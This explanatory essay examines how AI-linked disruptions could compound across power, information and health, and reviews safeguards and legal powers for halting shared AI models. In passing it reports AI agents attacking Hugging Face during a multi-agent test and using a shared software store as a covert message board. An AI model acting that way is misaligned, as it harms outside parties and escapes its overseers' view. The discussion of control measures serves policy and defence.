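There is less evidence that false reports can disrupt the power supply. In 2020, Gururaghav Raman and co-authors simulated the effect of false messages to electricity customers in London and found that the messages could in principle black out parts of the city. The result relied on how survey respondents said they would act, and people often ignore messages they say they would act on.

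### Distrust and COVID-19

COVID-19 produced the best measurements of how trust affects the response to a disease. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another more. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%. But countries with high trust also differ in many other ways, so trust may not be the cause.

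Experiments can isolate the effect of false information more reliably. Sahil Loomba and co-authors showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The share of people who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points in both countries. The researchers measured intentions immediately after a single exposure, so some of the effect may have faded later.

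Jennifer Allen and co-authors combined such experiments with records of what American Facebook users had seen. They estimated in 2024 that posts fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points on average, because few people saw them. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points. Many of these were accurate news stories with alarming headlines about rare deaths. A swarm might therefore do more damage by promoting true but misleading stories than by inventing false ones, and a filter for false claims would miss the true stories.

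Distrust during the pandemic also led to damage to infrastructure. In the spring of 2020, people who believed that 5G signals caused or spread COVID-19 set fire to dozens of British phone masts, including one that served an emergency hospital in Birmingham. Harm passed through all three domains, from a disease to a false belief to damaged communications. The chain ended there because the network had many other masts and very few people who saw the claim set fires.

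### An illustrative sum

Even a few such links can make a joint disaster much more likely than it would be if the harms were independent. Suppose a long blackout, a serious breakdown of public trust and a dangerous outbreak each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a blackout instead raises the chance of each of the other two to 20%, the chance of all three becomes 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times higher.

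All these inputs are invented. The result is very sensitive to the 20%, because it enters the sum twice:

| Chance of each later disruption after the first | Chance of the whole sequence in a year | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
| 2% | 1 in 250,000 | 4 times |
| 5% | 1 in 40,000 | 25 times |
| 20% | 1 in 2,500 | 400 times |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 2,500 times |

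For the links described above, 20% is probably much too high in ordinary conditions. Blackouts, for example, have very rarely led to dangerous outbreaks. They are more likely to worsen an existing outbreak than to start one.

A large multiplier can also mislead, because it may only mean that the disruptions were extremely unlikely to coincide by chance. If the first disruption had a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, and the others also had a 0.1% chance each when independent, the sequence would be 40,000 times more likely than under independence but would happen only once in 25,000 years.

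The sum doesn't describe a deliberate attack well either. An attacker could plan to spread false reports during a blackout even if neither would cause the other, so the chance of both happening together would depend on the attacker's ability and intentions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the expected loss from the probability of a particular catastrophe, and interactions can affect the two very differently. Suppose an outbreak and a blackout each have an independent 1% chance of happening in a given year. The outbreak would kill 10,000 people, or 15,000 if it coincided with the blackout. The outbreak alone accounts for an average of 100 deaths a year, and the interaction adds only half a death. But if "catastrophe" means more than 12,000 deaths, the interaction raises its probability from zero to 1 in 10,000 a year. A study of the worst cases would therefore need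 to include the interaction, even though a study of average losses could reasonably ignore it.

### Past crises and their limits

Sceptics can point out that the damage from combined crises has always had a limit. Troop movements during the First World War helped spread the 1918 influenza pandemic, while censors in several countries suppressed news of it. The pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, but the world recovered.

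Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by pointing out that earlier civilisations were far less connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. But connections also helped people respond. Scientists shared the virus's genome within weeks of the first reports and developed vaccines within a year. Electricity and internet services largely kept working, which allowed many people to stay at home.

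History is therefore good evidence against an unlimited chain of crises, but much weaker evidence against a catastrophe that causes mass death. The death toll of the 1918 pandemic was about a million times the thresholds used in American state laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a claim about permanent collapse must also explain why people could not recover. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales gives much evidence that recovery would be impossible.

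### Whether societies adapt fast enough

People also learn from disruptions, which is consistent with the resilience view. In the spring of 2020, the operator of New York's power grid had some of its control-room staff live at work so that they would not catch COVID-19. A month after the false AP report, Twitter introduced a second security check at login.

Accounts don't always use a second login check, even when one is available. In January 2024, someone took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account and posted false news that moved the price of bitcoin. The account didn't have the check switched on.

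Bales' argument about capacity explains how adaptation could fail more generally. The people who would improve the system after one emergency may still be dealing with that emergency when the next arrives. At its peaks, COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. The danger depends on how often emergencies happen. Suppose emergencies arrive at random and each takes two months to recover from. At an average of one every five years, the chance that another arrives during the recovery is about 3%. At two a year, it is about 28%, even if no emergency makes another more likely.

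AI might make emergencies more frequent, but it might also shorten recovery. If it doubled the number of emergencies and halved the recovery time, the chance of an overlap would stay the same. Whether harms accumulate therefore depends on whether the number of emergencies rises faster than recovery time falls, and nobody has measured this across all three domains.

### Long stories and many routes

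Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario requires many things to go wrong. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole story has only an 11% chance, and most steps in a disaster story should be given much less than 80%. People tend to overlook how added detail lowers a story's probability because it also makes the story more convincing.

A defender can answer that the hypothesis doesn't depend on any single story. If there were a hundred independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but the routes are unlikely to be independent. Most of them require engineers to fail to restore power, or governments to fail to cooperate, for a long time. If such a failure has only a 1% chance, a hundred routes that all depend on it have a combined chance of no more than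 1%.

The shared steps are useful to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, since faster restoration of power would block many routes at once.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that its complexity is an advantage because it shows people what to monitor. But monitoring only helps if someone can say beforehand which measurements would be a warning and which would be reassuring. Until then, almost any mixture of bad news could seem to support the hypothesis.

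### Records that could measure the links

Researchers could estimate some of these links from existing records. American utilities have to report major power disturbances to the Department of Energy. Researchers could match these reports with death certificates, hospital admissions and the number of laboratory tests to see how harm grows with the length of an outage. Records of telephone failures would help separate the effect of lost communications from that of lost power, though the American regulator keeps many of them confidential.

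Stock exchanges record the time of every order, and American regulators can trace most orders to the firms that placed them. Comparing these records with the times when known false reports appeared could show how much of the reaction came from automated traders. For disease, vaccination registers and repeated surveys of trust would be more informative than comparisons between countries, especially if a false story had reached some towns but not others.

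Counting how often one disruption follows another would test the illustrative calculation directly. If a long blackout had a 20% chance of leading to a later disruption, 50 blackouts would produce about ten, compared with an average of 0.5 at a 1% chance. Researchers could easily distinguish 20% from 1% with records of that size, but not 2% from 1%. That smaller difference still matters, because doubling the chance at each step makes the three-part sequence four times as likely.

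Researchers would also have to allow for common causes, since a hurricane can cut the power and spread disease without either causing the other. Timing can also mislead. The Associated Press article *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that the FAA began using a new AI system for predicting air traffic nationwide three days before the ground stop of November 2026, and that officials say the two were unrelated.

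Few of these records show whether AI played any part, so researchers can use them to measure how strongly the domains affect one another but not how AI changes that. Measuring AI's effect would require incident reports that state which AI services were running, what they did and how long people took to recover without them.

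## Safeguards on the links between AI services

Most safeguards on the links between AI services, such as incident reports that state which services were running, are most useful when many organisations adopt them. A hospital can test its own AI service, but it can't inspect an agent at another company. Other industries have used versions of most of these safeguards for years. The difficulty is getting enough AI companies and customers to adopt them together.

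### Who can act on which links

In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort groups of AI agents by the rules that every agent in the group must follow. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent and can test, monitor or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In "open environments", agents deal with strangers on the internet and no common rules apply. Reid and colleagues also identify whether the company that deploys the agent, the body that sets the common rules, or nobody yet could act on each kind of failure.

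The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely designed them to work together. Most agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks. This leaves some time to build safeguards before companies depend on links between agents.

The framework is clearest when agents deal with one another directly. When a hospital and a grid operator are connected only by using the same model, no common agreement requires either to disclose which model it uses. Reid and colleagues also make no policy recommendations and don't rank the safeguards by how well they work. A regulator can therefore use the framework to identify who could act, but not to decide which measure to fund first.

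### Identifying agents and tracing their actions

An agent that cheats under one name can return under another, and one operator can use thousands of names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A verifiable identity would prevent this by tying each agent to a legally responsible person or company through a cryptographic credential that others can check.

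Payment companies already use something similar. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop and both banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. This works because Mastercard sets the rules for everyone involved. The open internet has no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service, largely solved a similar problem for websites, but Reid and colleagues think no single party has the standing or the money to do the same for agents. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who is relying on it.

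Identifying an agent shows who is responsible for it but doesn't make it behave well. OpenAI's agents had a known owner when they attacked Hugging Face. An attacker would also have no reason to register, so credentials would offer little protection unless services turned away agents without them, and services that did so could lose customers.

Shared logs would help investigators reconstruct how a mistake passed from one company to another. Each company would sign a record of what its own agents did, and investigators could join these records. A signature shows that the company stands by its record and hasn't altered it since signing, but the record may have been false from the start. Investigators also need usable records from every company along the chain. If ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping them, investigators can trace the whole chain only about 35% of the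 time (0.9^10).

Companies that don't want to reveal customers' data could share patterns instead. Thirteen banks improved their fraud detection this way in a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank messaging network. Agents should be able to add entries to a shared log without reading one another's, because OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board.

Joint incident reporting would let AI companies learn of a fault without each having to discover it. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that were already publicly known, while companies keep less visible failures to themselves. Aviation has done better, with NASA collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers since 1976. Those who promptly report an honest mistake usually avoid a penalty, and AI companies would probably need similar legal protection. Because reports can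 also alert attackers to unrepaired faults, Tomašev and colleagues propose showing them only to vetted people and approved monitoring systems.

### Limits on delegation and automatic halts

When an agent passes work to other agents, its authority can spread further than its owner intended. Reid and colleagues describe a company that allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000. While the agent is negotiating, the company corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit.

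Checking again before every commitment would prevent this mistake. Another safeguard is to give each helper agent only part of its parent's authority. Suppose an agent that may spend $10,000 creates ten helpers, and each of those creates ten more. If every agent has its own $10,000 limit, the 111 agents can spend $1.11 million in total. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole group.

Companies have long limited what their staff and software are authorized to do, and each can limit its own agents without waiting for others. These limits don't prevent an agent from persuading another company's agent to act, because persuasion doesn't require passing on any authority. They also can't stop several permitted actions from adding up to a harmful project, as can happen in biology.

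Circuit breakers are designed for failures that spread faster than people can respond. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. If transactions rose suddenly, the breaker might first make each one more expensive, then limit how often certain agents can act, and finally pause all nonessential activity. A marketplace operator could install these rules by itself, but no operator can halt agents across many platforms. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

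Most practical experience with automatic halts comes from stock exchanges, and some of it is discouraging. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the halt. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. AI agents could also rush to act before a halt, or keep their activity just below the limit. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the limits secret for this reason, but this would also make it harder for honest companies to prepare for a halt.

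### Different models and joint tests

Using different models protects against common-cause failure. Aircraft makers do the same, and the Airbus A320 has flight-control computers of two designs from different manufacturers. A company gains little from variety on its own, so regulators or large buyers would probably have to require it. The closest existing rule may be the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave it. The Act doesn't cap the share of banks that may use the same supplier, so much of the shared risk remains.

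A diversity rule could also do harm if it forced hospitals to use models that make more mistakes. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to backups and checking systems, where independence matters more than average accuracy.

Joint tests are meant to find failures that appear only when agents from different companies interact. They should include a hostile agent. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Researchers are building shared test environments, but companies would have to submit agents that their competitors could then study. Results also go out of date, since a booking agent tested against a handful of others may face dozens six months later. The tests also need strong containment, because the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of many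 agents.

### Agent markets with controlled boundaries

Tomašev and colleagues propose combining many of these measures in a market built for AI agents. The agents would trade with one another inside a "sandbox" separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Anything entering or leaving would pass through a monitored gateway, and a person would have to approve actions with consequences outside it. To enter, an agent would need a verified owner, a registered role and proof that authorised people could interrupt it.

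The market would also give owners financial reasons to keep their agents safe. An agent might pay a fee for filling a shared database with repetitive text. Before a high-stakes task, its owner would deposit money and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. The deposit might have to be much larger than the gain from an offence. If the overseer catches only one offence in ten, it would take a $1 million deposit to offset the gain from an offence worth $100,000.

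The design lets regulators observe and restrict what passes between agents, which is also the main advantage of Drexler's services. Tomašev and colleagues plan several layers of defence, and they expect the combination to work if the layers fail for largely different reasons.

The main weakness is the boundary between the market and the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, concedes that a completely sealed market "would be useless", because its value comes from affecting the world outside. But every gateway can also let harm out. If agents attempted a million outside actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only 1% would take about ten people, but software would then have to select the actions that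 most need checking.

No single company can keep the boundary closed, because agents can trade elsewhere if a competitor offers an open market. Safer agents may also cost more and lose business to careless ones. Someone has to run the identity register and the emergency controls, and anyone who gained control of them could misuse them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed. The best place to start is probably a narrow market with one operator, such as one where agents bid for advertising space. The proposal is much less convincing for services whose purpose is to act on a power grid.

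### A decision to stop a shared model

Suppose engineers find that a widely used model sometimes misses the last entries in a long document. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' records, a grid operator to turn weather reports into demand forecasts, and a news platform to summarise articles and look for coordinated fake accounts. The developer can fix the fault, but doesn't know how long that will take. The figures in this example are invented.

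A hospital uses an AI service to summarise 2,000 patient records a day. The service omits an entry from one record in a thousand, and one omission in twenty is dangerous, such as a missing allergy. If the service keeps running, there will be one dangerous omission every ten days. If it stops, staff will need six minutes to read each record, or 200 hours a day. The ten staff available can read 800 records in a shift, which leaves 1,200 patients a day waiting. The hospital would do better to keep the service running for now and have staff check the last page of each record, as long as they can do that quickly.

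The grid operator can return to an older forecasting method, but its typical error is 4% instead of 2%. When demand is 20,000 megawatts, that raises it from 400 to 800 megawatts, so the operator has to keep more power stations ready. The operator can manage this with a few hours' notice, but it could be dangerous on a cold evening when every station is already running.

The news platform loses little if it stops publishing summaries, which may have left out corrections at the end of articles. Stopping its search for fake accounts would do more harm, especially if rumours about the halt are spreading.

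An immediate halt for everyone could therefore do more harm than the fault, and could also start a cascade. Suppose the model handles 60% of all requests to AI services, and two rivals handle 20% each and can increase their work by a quarter. Together, the rivals can take on another 10% of all requests, only a sixth of the displaced work. If everyone switches at once, the rivals slow down or fail, even for customers who never used the faulty model. The hospital might then have to compete with homework apps for computing capacity. Meanwhile, the grid would be running on poorer forecasts, and a power cut would make the hospital's problems worse.

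Whether to halt the model depends on how much harm the fault does per hour (*a*), how much harm continues per hour once the model is off (*b*), and the one-off harm from switching suddenly (*K*). If *a* is greater than *b*, a halt does less harm overall when the repair will take longer than *K*/(*a* − *b*) hours. With *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *K* = 60, that threshold is 20 hours. Good preparation makes it safer to stop early. If it reduces *b* to 1 and *K* to 8, the threshold falls to two hours. If *b* is greater than *a*, as in the hospital, a halt does more harm however long the repair takes. An attacker exploiting the fault could change the answer by quickly raising *a*.

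Fallbacks must be in place before anyone finds the fault. The hospital needs trained staff and a way to decide which records to read first. The grid operator needs spare generating capacity and a forecasting method that doesn't use the model. The news platform needs editors and a separate tool for finding fake accounts. Essential customers also need contracts that reserve capacity on another model, since a promise of "best efforts" gives them little protection when everyone requests capacity at once. The developer could keep an earlier version ready, although that version might have the same fault without anyone having noticed.

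With these in place, the developer could stop the news summaries immediately, move the grid operator once reserves were ready, and leave the hospital until last. But it would need to know what each customer used the model for, and it often won't know this when customers buy through another company.

### Who can order a halt

A developer can usually shut down a model running on its own servers, and a customer can stop using it. Governments' powers to stop a model are narrower and less consistent.

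The European Commission has the clearest power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider first, and the article sets no emergency timetable. The power covers the EU market, so the same model could keep running elsewhere.

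The United States has no general law of this kind. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary cooperation on national security tests and ruled out compulsory licences before release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to much the same effect as a halt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and that it disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

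As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the US directive did not itself order a general shutdown. Anthropic presumably couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The actual scope of a halt therefore depends on what a developer knows about its users. Customers could still fall back on Anthropic's other models, which a broader order might have made unavailable.

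The order was also a poor template for an emergency power. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter gave no specifics about the danger, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible way around the model's safeguards. The company thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but a hospital would want much the same information before switching off its AI service.

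President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives nobody the power to halt a model against its developer's wishes.

State laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect. In November, a California government report proposed letting officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.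 Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The legislature would first have to create this power.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing would not count, which seems to exclude the attack on Hugging Face. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), such laws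 have support in both parties, but divided government will probably make their scope and timing uncertain.

These powers and proposals are poorly suited to the shared-model example. A model that overlooks the end of a document may not be an imminent catastrophe, even if it is harming patients in many hospitals. If its weights are open, no order can recall it. An order from one country can also disable a service in another, where officials may have had no chance to prepare. EU law requires hospitals and energy companies to plan for disruption, but not specifically for the sudden loss of an AI model.

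Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the procedure for a shutdown. A developer could begin by notifying customers, switching off one model for an hour when usage is low, and checking which fallbacks worked.
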